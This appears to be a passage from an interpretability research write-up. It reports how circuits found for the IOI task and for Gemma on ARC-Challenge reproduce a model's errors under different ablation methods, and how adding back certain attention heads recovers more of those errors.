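With optimal constants instead of averages, the hand-found circuit and the smaller ACDC circuit had higher agreement on correct prompts and reproduced more errors. For the other two circuits, agreement on correct prompts rose by 16 and 24 points, but they reproduced fewer errors.

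The rarity of errors may contribute to the gap on IOI, where only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to train the constants were errors. Matching the full model's output on average then depends almost entirely on the prompts it gets right. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the share of errors reproduced under mean ablation rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity can't be the full explanation, though. For Gemma on ARC-Challenge, errors made up 38.4% of the prompts used for the search, and a circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of correct choices and only 54.4% of wrong ones. (That test used counterfactual activations.)

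The hand-found IOI circuit also leaves out heads that contribute to the model's errors. Using mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 selected combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

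Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. Replacing that information with its value for "snack" returned the circuit to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. A constant can't carry information that varies between prompts, so no constant could make up for leaving these heads out.
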